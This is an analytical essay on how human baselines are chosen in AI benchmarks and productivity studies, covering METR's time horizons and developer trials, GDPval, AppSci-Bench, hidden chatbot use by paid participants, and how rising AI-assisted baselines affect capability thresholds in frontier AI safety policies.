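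No professional in the study worked this way. The formula assumes that a professional always recognises bad work, but the physicians and online workers in earlier experiments often did not. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes. On the other hand, they point out that professionals would learn to prompt the model better and review its work faster.

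According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the professionals by February 2026, but AI's economic effects were still muted. The essay's explanation is that benchmarks need clean, self-contained tasks, and real work is messy. Patwardhan and colleagues have some evidence for this, in that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

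Another part of the explanation may be whom the AI agents were compared with. The essay's author tested agents on three tasks from their own job and found none of the results good enough to use. The standard was a person who knows the background, has all the usual software and already uses GPT-5.2 in place of a search engine. That is much more demanding than a professional's sample of past work.

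### How METR measures the length of a task

METR uses people to measure how long its tasks are, instead of scoring them against the AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. They paid people, called baseliners, to do software and research tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times.

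They then fitted a curve for each model, in which the chance that it succeeds on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its human baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and affordances as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

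The equal treatment does not extend to AI assistants. METR's instructions for HCAST, the source of 97 of the original 170 tasks, let baseliners use their own code editor and any tools that fitted their usual way of working. They could search the web even on tasks whose instructions forbade it. They could not use any AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, nor could they use Wolfram Alpha or online services that require an account. Google counted as search and ChatGPT as AI, but the distinction has since become harder to draw because some search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, as the Microsoft researchers who banned search for their physicians pointed out.

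METR's baseline is therefore people who use tools but not AI. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person without AI two hours. If AI assistants made people twice as fast on every task, measuring against people with AI would halve the length of each task, and the same model would have a time horizon of one hour. Real assistants help more with some tasks than with others, so the correction would not be a single factor.

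Familiarity with the code makes an even larger difference. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on some of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

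By comparison, METR's experiments on developers who use AI have so far found much smaller speed-ups. A software milestone may therefore depend more on whether the human is a newcomer or a maintainer than on whether they have an AI assistant.

METR also leaves failed attempts out of its human times, though only 286 of the 558 attempts by baseliners on the longer tasks succeeded. One of the paper's main authors explains in a later note for METR that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. The author concedes that counting a failure after, say, five hours as a sign that the task takes longer than five would raise the estimated task times. It would also lengthen the models' time horizons, so leaving failures out makes AI look less capable. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post, complains that baseliners could drop tasks they were stuck on and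 mostly had to stop after eight hours. Its writer softened the criticism after METR's researchers replied.

METR's scale of human completion times is also least reliable for the longest tasks, the ones today's best models are tackling. The researchers estimated the times for 21 of the original tasks themselves, and most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, according to the later note. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

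### AppSci-Bench lets the humans use Claude Code

AppSci-Bench (Srivastava et al.), which tests how well AI models build AI agents, took the opposite approach to METR's by comparing an AI model with people who could use that same model. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and neither had written the task. They had about four hours, could question a simulated customer, and could use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8. The AI side was Opus 4.8 working alone in the researchers' software, AppSci-Agent, with scores averaged over three successful attempts.

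| Task | Weaker person | Stronger person | Opus 4.8 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Analysing customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

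The agent trailed the stronger of the two people on six of the seven tasks, but this is weak evidence that people with Opus 4.8 do better than the agent. If they were no better, and each attempt was equally likely to land above or below the agent's score, the better of two attempts would still beat the agent three times in four. Over seven tasks, it would win six or more about 44% of the time. Against the average of the two people, the agent was ahead on three tasks and behind on four, one of them by a single point. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that neither side is consistently ahead.

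Two people cannot establish much about any single task. On customer calls they scored 0.45 and 0.74, an average of about 0.6. The usual 95% interval for two results multiplies the standard error by 12.7, which gives 0.6 plus or minus 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores therefore hardly narrow down how the average participant would do. The invoice task is the humans' most convincing win because both scored 0.99, but the agent's three attempts varied so much that one bad attempt may explain its low average.

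The comparison is meant to measure whether a person still adds anything to Opus 4.8, but the people used Claude Code and the agent did not. That software can make a large difference. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in AppSci-Agent under the same optimisation setting, although it also used more computing in Claude Code. Scores from Opus 4.8 working alone in Claude Code would have separated the person's contribution from the software's.

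The people got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5. Among the strongest models, attempts that uncovered more requirements tended to score higher, but the link was weak. This suggests that people who work with AI may help by finding out what the customer wants.

Srivastava and colleagues call these results a human baseline and introduce them with the remark that "non-AI baselines are rare". They disclose that the participants could use Claude Code, so the full section isn't misleading, but someone who sees only the label might well take it for a baseline like METR's.

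| Benchmark | People | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Skilled people from other fields | Over 30 minutes on average | Unrestricted web access |
| FrontierMath competition | Eight teams of undergraduates and experts | 4.5 hours for 23 problems | Internet and code, no generative AI |
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | About 7 hours a task, by their own report | No stated rule, described as "unaided" |
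| METR's time horizons | Contractors with about five years' experience | As long as the task took, mostly up to 8 hours | Own software and web search, no AI tools |
| AppSci-Bench | Two people per task | About 4 hours | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |

### Reporting standards

Better reporting would make these differences easier to see. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues argued for more rigorous and transparent human baselines and proposed a checklist for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their criticism that the reports companies publish with new models may claim a model scores above the human average without defining how expert the humans were.

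Under the baselines section of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer who used a human baseline should describe who the participants were and how it recruited them, give statistics on their performance, and explain how their test differed from the AI's. The developer should also explain how it got their best performance, including the rules on time and resources. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of comparison.

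These rules would have improved several of the benchmarks above. GDPval would have had to state which tools the professionals used, and AppSci-Bench would have had to say that the people and the agent used different software. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* applies only to tests for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, and it covers only how well they are reported. A developer could compare its model with a weak human baseline, such as two students without internet access, and still comply fully by describing that baseline accurately.

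### Proposals to score the team

In 2025, Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed centaur evaluations, which would go further than better reporting by testing people and AI together. Their suggestions include randomised trials that vary the amount of computing or human time to measure its value, and permanent competitions with public rankings.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case but focus more on how benchmarks affect developers. They argue that companies build what benchmarks reward, so tests of AI alone push them towards systems that replace people. Such tests do not reward an AI for asking a good question, admitting that it is unsure or helping its user learn. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be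 wrong. ChatBench found a related result: the better model's lead was much smaller when people used the models.

For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real problems from open-source software projects to compare four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working with the AI in real time, and people who hand it work and check the results later. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how fast, how often people were right to accept or override the AI, and how well people did without AI before and after. The override records would show whether people's corrections improve on the AI's answers.

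The argument about incentives is separate from the question of measurement. Even someone who thinks it would be fine for AI to replace people in a job needs a team score to know whether it can do so without loss. Kulveit and colleagues also want to keep tests of AI alone. They write that a self-driving car certainly needs to pass tests by itself, even though it will share the road with human drivers.

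On the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had written a task for METR suggested a smaller change. Evaluators would keep publishing the ordinary time horizon and add a "centaur" one, based on how hard a task is for a smart person with the best available AI.

In a hypothetical example, two tasks each take a person two hours without AI. The AI can do the first by itself, so a person using it needs only ten minutes to write the request and check the result. The AI is nearly useless on the second, which still takes the person 110 minutes. METR's measure would count both tasks as two hours long. The centaur measure would count them as 10 and 110 minutes long, so a task's length would reflect how much human work is left in it. The same model could have an ordinary time horizon of many hours and a centaur time horizon of well under an hour.

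METR would need new data for this. According to the later METR note, working out how much AI speeds up research requires knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves when they have an AI of a given ability. Getting those figures would take something like screen recordings or logs from coding software. Anthropic already publishes a measure roughly similar to the centaur time horizon, based on the longest tasks that succeed in real sessions with its model Claude. Kulveit and colleagues observe that this tacitly measures people and AI together, because the user picks tasks that suit the AI and corrects it along the way. For the same reason, it would be a poor guide to how a human-AI team would do on tasks chosen by someone else.

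### The case against team scores

The most obvious objection to AI-assisted baselines is the time they would take. METR's original baselines took 2,529 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, but METR can reuse them for every new model. It would have to redo AI-assisted baselines for each one. METR added at least seven models to its chart between February and May 2026. Even if assistance halved the time people needed, redoing the baselines for all seven would have taken over 8,800 hours. The same people also could not repeat the same tasks, because they would remember the solutions.

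Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit participants through crowdsourcing. Researchers could also use AI models that imitate human users, though only for early screening, since such models probably miss people's biases and fatigue. The ChatBench researchers got mixed results from simulated users, which supports that caution. Kulveit and colleagues would wait to run the full test with real people until a system is close to deployment. This would make the cost manageable, but a forecaster who wanted a continuous record of how people with AI compare with AI alone would get only occasional results.

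Team scores also depend on who is in the team. Kulveit and colleagues call participants' skill at working with AI a particularly important confounding variable and say that researchers need a way to measure it. On AppSci-Bench, the two people who attempted the same task with the same AI differed by about 17 points on average. That is roughly the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in AppSci-Agent, although the two gaps come from different scoring methods. A company could therefore make its new model look like a better teammate by hiring more skilled participants. Crowdsourcing would lower the cost, but the participants would be less skilled at the task and probably less practiced with the AI, and practice can matter a lot, as it did in freestyle chess.

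The results would go out of date even with better recruitment. Srivastava and colleagues' participants worked with Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 has since scored higher than Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. The participants' scores may still be useful to an employer who has not upgraded. To find out whether a person would improve on Opus 5, the researchers would have to recruit people again.

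## What happens when people no longer work without AI

A baseline of people working without AI stays usable for years, but evaluators need a new one whenever they write new tasks. Each new baseline requires skilled people who are willing to work without AI, and METR had trouble finding enough of them when it tried to repeat an experiment on programmers. People who appear to be working without AI may also be using it without saying so, or may have learned their skills from it.

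### METR's experiment of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how much AI helped skilled programmers with their ordinary work. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

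Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they still had their usual software and search engines, so the baseline was humans using tools.

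The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation log *T* = *α* + *β*·*AI* + *δ* log *F*. Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast for doing the task without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is *e*^*β* − 1. They included the forecast because it is a good guide to how long a task will take, which makes the estimate more precise. It also corrects for the coin flips having happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI condition. Tasks where AI was allowed took 34% longer in a simple comparison of averages, and 19% longer after this adjustment.

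The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, although it had slowed them down. Becker and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to how well the developers knew their code, and say AI may well speed up people working on new or unfamiliar projects.

The experiment also showed that researchers could still get people to work without AI in the spring of 2025. Becker and colleagues checked screen recordings of 54 tasks on which they had barred AI and found that developers had used it on three, at least once apparently by accident. However, the researchers suspected that heavy AI users might have been less likely to sign up. One participant later said they were unlikely to join another round because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

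### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It kept the coin flip and still let developers choose their own tasks, but cut the pay to $50 an hour. In February 2026, with data on more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) announced that the results were an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping and that it would change the design.

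| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second experiment include zero, so the data alone do not show that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than these figures suggest, because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment.

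More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI for half of their work. Those who did take part were also more selective about the tasks they submitted, and 30% to 50% told METR that they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

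This biases the estimate downwards. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven and 90% on the other three. METR would measure an average saving of 34% if she submitted all ten, but only 10% if she held back the three on which AI helps most.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip barred AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they skipped the hardest ones, the tasks they did finish would make work without AI look faster than it is, which would again hide some of the benefit of AI. Other developers ran AI agents on one task while working on another, and could not easily say how long each had taken.

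The argument that the estimate is biased downwards depends on developers knowing where AI helps them, and those in the first experiment badly misjudged its effect. Still, someone who expects a task to take ten times as long without AI is unlikely to be entirely wrong. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. It also says that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. However, the missing developers include the most active AI users, who may be of most interest.

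The lower pay makes it harder to tell why people stayed away. METR concludes from interviews and surveys that developers did so mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but acknowledges that the pay cut probably contributed. Pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how many developers would have accepted the original $150.

METR listed six ways to continue. Three would still have people work without AI: running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay; having METR set the tasks; and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Setting the tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to one condition would also remove the choice of tasks, but METR expects it to deter even more of the people who rely on AI. The other three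 were to observe how developers use AI, to send them questionnaires, and to test AI agents by themselves.

### METR's later estimates, without a control group

METR has since tried several of these alternatives, each of which uses something cheaper in place of people working without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a language model's estimates. A researcher collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff and asked GPT-5 how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent.

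The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound. Compared with 34 human estimates, the model's time estimates were usually too long and typically off by a factor of two to three. People also choose AI for the tasks it suits, and some of those tasks are hardly worth doing. One staff member estimated, for a sample of eight pieces of their work, that the pieces they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

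METR (2026) then asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median answers were that AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. The workers recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first experiment were working more slowly with it. The workers and the developers did different work, but METR's own staff, who knew about that experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

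METR researcher Thomas Kwa used older output as the comparison. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher got done. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about the code matters a great deal because the amount of code can rise without the work going any faster. In the 2025 experiment, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, even though they took longer, but the increase in lines was not statistically significant.

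METR published its most recent estimate on 5 November 2026, after starting a review of Anthropic's internal data in August. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

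This compares Anthropic with itself in 2024 and 2025, when its staff presumably already used AI. It therefore measures how much faster the company has become since then, not how it would do without AI. Outsiders also have to take much of the result on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

### Undisclosed AI use by paid participants

Many researchers get their human baselines from websites where people do small tasks for pay. These workers have a reason to use chatbots, which let them finish more tasks in an hour. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used chatbots about half a year after ChatGPT's release. They paid workers $1 to shorten the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. The instructions did not mention AI.

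To find out who had used ChatGPT, the researchers trained a program to tell its summaries from human ones. Their human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries from an earlier study of the same task, and they had ChatGPT write 320 summaries. The program was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from its training. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not written by ChatGPT, and 15 (33%) as almost certainly written by it.

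They also recorded keystrokes and pasting. The program classified as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting, which suggests that it rarely misclassified human writing. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because many workers had copied phrases from the abstract. The sample was small and chatbots summarise easily, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. They also date from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now.

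Hidden AI use makes the human baseline too high. Let *U* be the average score of people working alone, *A* the average with AI, and *s* the share who secretly use it. If the secret users do as well as anyone else with AI, the recorded baseline is (1 − *s*)*U* + *sA*, and the measured uplift is (1 − *s*) times the real one. Suppose people score 50 alone and 80 with AI. If a third of them secretly use AI, the baseline is 60 and the uplift is 20 points instead of 30. A model that scored 55 would then appear worse than unaided people, although it is better. At the 6% rate METR found in its recordings, the error would be slight.

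The detection method needed summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Researchers with a new task have no such collection, and general-purpose detectors did worse. One recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. A program that looks for ChatGPT's writing style also can't catch someone who rewrites a chatbot's answer in their own words or uses it to pick an option in a multiple-choice test. Researchers can make cheating harder by blocking paste, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their human persuaders, but only watching the participant's screen and surroundings would catch a second device.

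### Go players who learned from AI

People can also learn from AI and then perform without it. The best-studied example is the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016, and since 2017 anyone has been able to study with free programs stronger than any human. In a 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues examined the effect on professionals, using a database of 5.8 million moves, according to Scientific American.

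To measure the quality of Go players' decisions, Shin and colleagues had a strong program estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen itself. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference, so a move that leaves a 50% chance of winning scores 92 if the program's move would have left 58%. They measured novelty by how early in each game a player made a move that nobody in the database had made before in that position. Both decision quality and novelty rose after superhuman programs appeared, and new moves tended to be better ones. Shin and colleagues concluded that AI had improved human decisions by making players more inventive. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a competitive Go player, explains and criticises their method.

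The Go player doubts that professionals became better at making decisions. An earlier paper by a related group of researchers had found improvement only up to move 60, and the 2023 study looked only at those moves, out of around 240 in a full game. Strong players play most of the opening from memory, using standard sequences in the corners and along the sides. On this view, professionals have memorised the openings AI plays most often, and their play has not improved in the part of the game that usually decides the result.

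Shin and colleagues considered memorisation as an explanation and rejected it, because moves also improved once a player's game no longer matched known games. The Go player replies that this test suits chess, where the whole board matters to each move, but not Go, where the corners hardly affect one another early on. In one of the player's own practice games, the position did not appear in an online database from move 7 onward, yet up to move 36 both players had used only memorised local sequences.

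This objection is convincing about the openings, but the evidence that play after move 60 has not improved is weaker. As the player also points out, the score exaggerates early mistakes. On an empty board, changing White's compensation for moving second by one point shifts White's chance of winning from 60% to 44%. Someone whose chance has fallen to 10% can't lose more than 10 percentage points on one move. Improvements in late play are therefore harder to detect with this measure, and it may have missed some that professionals made.

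Professional Go players now play better openings without a computer than they did in 2015, so today's unaided players are a somewhat stronger human baseline than AlphaGo's opponents were. For that comparison, it does not matter much whether they understood the moves or memorised them. Memorised answers may help less in work where the problems do not repeat. For example, the debaters who trained against a more persuasive AI improved by only about one point.

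Relying on AI may also make people worse at working without it. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility for developers who spend more time using AI tools. AI would then appear to give a larger speed-up partly because developers had become slower without it. The experiment could not test this, but if it happens, an AI system could overtake unaided people without improving.

### Three ways to measure people without AI, and their costs

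The easiest option is a frozen baseline, which uses results that people produced before AI tools were common. No one has to give up AI tools to take part, or could have cheated with tools that did not yet exist. But old results cover only old tasks, and often there is no record of how much effort went into them.

METR faced this problem when it compared what people and AI agents must spend to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the human data came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had set 82 successive records since May 2024. The records show how much each improvement sped up training but not how long people worked on it, so METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500,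 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Some contributors may have used AI, since most of the contest took place after AI coding tools had become common.

Researchers can get new results on new tasks from supervised sessions, in which they choose the tasks, watch the participants and bar AI for a few hours, as Epoch AI did in its mathematics competition at MIT. This prevents people from withholding tasks and makes secret AI use difficult, but it takes a lot of staff time. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and the recordings covered only 29% of the developers' working time.

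A session of a few hours can't show how someone would do on a month's work in a familiar job. The strength of METR's 2025 experiment was that participants did familiar work, and how well people know the work can matter more than whether they have AI. Supervision also can't remove what participants have already learned from AI or restore skills they have lost by relying on it.

To measure people on their own work for longer, researchers would probably have to pay them to give up AI. The 2025 experiment took roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour. The cost is likely to rise as AI improves, because the same work will take more hours without AI than with it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. At $50 an hour, such a task would cost METR $100 if the coin flip allowed AI and $1,000 if it didn't.

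METR's 2026 survey gives a rough idea of what a longer period without AI would cost. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. If that means a month's salary, someone who earns $150,000 a year would want about $3,600 to go without it, and 50 such people would want about $180,000. METR considers this evidence weak. It estimated the salaries with an AI model, and some answers exceeded the respondent's entire pay. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so their employers might ask for much more.

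METR suggests following through on such questions by taking away some respondents' access to AI for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to name an honest price, and researchers could compare those who lost access with those who kept it. But the comparison would include only people who accepted the terms. The heaviest AI users would probably ask for the most money, so a researcher with a limited budget would lose them first, as METR did when it offered $50 an hour.

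## How a rising baseline changes a milestone

As fewer people agree to work without AI, evaluators will increasingly have to compare new systems with people who already use AI. This baseline rises whenever the AI they use improves, which can delay a milestone by years.

### Several dates from the same facts

Suppose people without AI produce 100 units of work a year. AI alone produces 25 units in year 0 and doubles its output every year. People who use AI produce the AI's output plus their own contribution, which is 100 units in year 0 and falls by 25 units a year as the AI takes over more of their work.

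| Year | AI alone | Human contribution | People with current AI | AI alone as a share of people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 20% |
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 67% |
| 3 | 200 | 25 | 225 | 89% |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 100% |

AI alone matches unaided people in year 2. If forecasters freeze the baseline at year 0, AI alone has to beat people using that year's AI, who produce 125 units, and it does so after about 2.3 years. If the baseline is instead people using the current AI, AI alone doesn't catch up until year 4, when people no longer add anything. Even then, it does better than they do only if dealing with people slows the work down.

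If the human contribution stays at 100 units, AI alone never catches up with people who use the current AI. It does overtake people whose AI is a year out of date, and employers often make that comparison when a new system goes on sale.

| Comparison class | AI catches up if the human contribution falls by 25 a year | AI catches up if the human contribution stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | Year 2 | Year 2 |
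| People with the AI of year 0 | Year 2.3 | Year 2.3 |
| People with AI that is one year old | Year 2.4 | Year 3 |
| People with current AI | Year 4 | Never |

Forecasters who agree on every figure in the first table could therefore give dates two years apart, and they would need different evidence to support those dates. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of doubling, AI alone would match unaided people in year 1 and the baseline frozen at year 0 in year 1.2. It would still not match people with current AI until year 4, because that date depends only on when people stop contributing. If people's contribution fell by 20 units a year instead of 25, that date would move to year 5 and the other two dates would not change.

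Measures such as METR's time horizon can help to forecast when AI will pass a fixed baseline, but they are much less help when the baseline is rising. For that, a forecaster would need a record of how much people add to the AI as it improves. Chess comes closest to having such a record, but there are long gaps in it.

A survey that asks about "today's workers" can also make a milestone appear to recede. In the example, a respondent who knew all the figures would answer 2.3 in year 0, 2.6 in year 2 and 3.2 in year 3, because workers in the later years would have better AI. Someone comparing the surveys might conclude that AI had improved more slowly than expected, although it had improved exactly as expected.

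Claims that AI has reached "human level" become ambiguous in the same way. In year 3, AI alone produces twice as much as unaided people and 1.6 times as much as people with the AI of year 0. But an employer who dismissed all its staff that year would lose 25 of 225 units of output, or 11%. So AI would have overtaken people even though the staff were still worth having.

### Ratios that hide progress

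Comparing AI with a rising baseline can also make fast progress look slow. If the human contribution stays at 100 units, AI alone produces 80% as much as people with AI in year 4 and 98% as much in year 8. Its output grows 16-fold in that time, but the ratio rises by less than a quarter because it can never exceed 100%.

Uplift can also stay the same while AI improves. Between year 0 and year 1 in the first table, the AI's output doubles, but people with AI are 1.25 times as productive as unaided people in both years. The AI's 25 extra units only replace 25 units that the people used to contribute.

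The distortion is larger if a company compares each new AI with the one its staff had a year earlier. From year 1 to year 4, the yearly gains are factors of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.78. A rule that takes effect when a new model doubles staff output would not have taken effect by year 4, though staff would be producing four times as much as people without AI. If the company had instead compared its staff with people without AI, the rule would have taken effect after about 2.8 years.

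The example assumes that people's contribution adds to the AI's, but in farming, people and machines multiply each other's output. If a person using AI could always produce 50% more than the AI alone, the AI alone would never catch up, and the gap would grow each year. In most of the medical trials, people with AI scored lower than the AI alone, so giving people AI would not delay the date when AI passed them. A rising baseline postpones a milestone only where people contribute something the AI lacks.

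### Naming a year

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used baselines from fixed years. For biological and chemical weapons, a model met the "High" threshold if it gave novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from tools available in 2021. For AI that improves itself, a model met the threshold if its help was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline.

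Novices using the tools of 2021 are close to a tool-assisted baseline, because those tools predate ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers could already use chatbots and AI code completion in 2024, so theirs is an AI-assisted baseline, fixed when that assistance was much weaker than it is now.

Fixing the baseline to the tools of a particular year, such as 2021, keeps a company from passing a danger threshold unnoticed in small steps. Suppose it released five models, each of which made novices 20% more successful than the one before. None would look alarming next to its predecessor, but together they would make novices about two and a half times as successful. A fixed baseline captures the whole increase. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular release makes the world more dangerous, because a new model could help novices far more than the tools of 2021 did, but no more than an existing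 free model does.

Hong and colleagues measured uplift against such a baseline in a trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks of the kind involved in working with viruses, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells in culture, 68.8% compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

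The control group's internet access matters because much of what a novice needs is probably already online. It also makes the group a fair stand-in for OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, though novices in 2025 could also find instructions and videos posted after 2021.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. So few people completed the tasks that a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about seven times in ten. The trial also used models that newer ones have surpassed. Researchers could halve the cost of a new trial by giving a 2026 model to new novices and comparing them with this trial's internet-only group. But the two groups would not be randomly assigned, and the new recruits might have better instructors or more laboratory experience. To keep random assignment, researchers would have to recruit a new control group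 as well and make sure its members worked without AI.

### Naming a past pace of progress

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research usually concern a company's progress rather than one person's output. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024 as its baseline and gave a doubling of that rate as an example of substantial acceleration. The comparison is therefore with the researchers of those years, using the staff, computers and software they had.

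Anthropic has reworded a similar threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), which sets out rules for managing the risks of its models, the test was whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. After readers pointed out unclear language, Anthropic published a clearer definition in April, which it did not consider a significant change of substance.

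*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a later wording of the milestone, under which the pace has doubled once one year brings two years of progress at the baseline pace. Anthropic now compares its pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

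Each comparison corrects a weakness in the other. The expected pace without AI accounts for the company's growth in staff and computing power since 2024, so ordinary growth does not count as acceleration by AI. However, nobody can observe this pace, for the same reason that METR could not get a reliable control group of programmers. The fastest past pace is on record, and using the fastest keeps a slow spell from making later progress look like a breakthrough. But that record gets older every year, and it dates from when the company was smaller.

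Whether a company has at least doubled its pace can depend on which earlier period is used as the baseline. Suppose a company gained 10 points a year on an index before 2024, 15 a year in 2024 and 2025, and 25 in 2026. Its 2026 pace is 2.5 times its pace before 2024 but only about 1.7 times its pace in 2024 and 2025.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold in November 2026

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This doesn't settle whether the company has met its threshold, because METR's comparison period, which began in March 2024, is not the baseline in Anthropic's policy. If AI was already speeding up the company's staff by then, the pace without AI was slower, and the acceleration relative to it is more than twofold. However, according to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case the estimate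 is too high.

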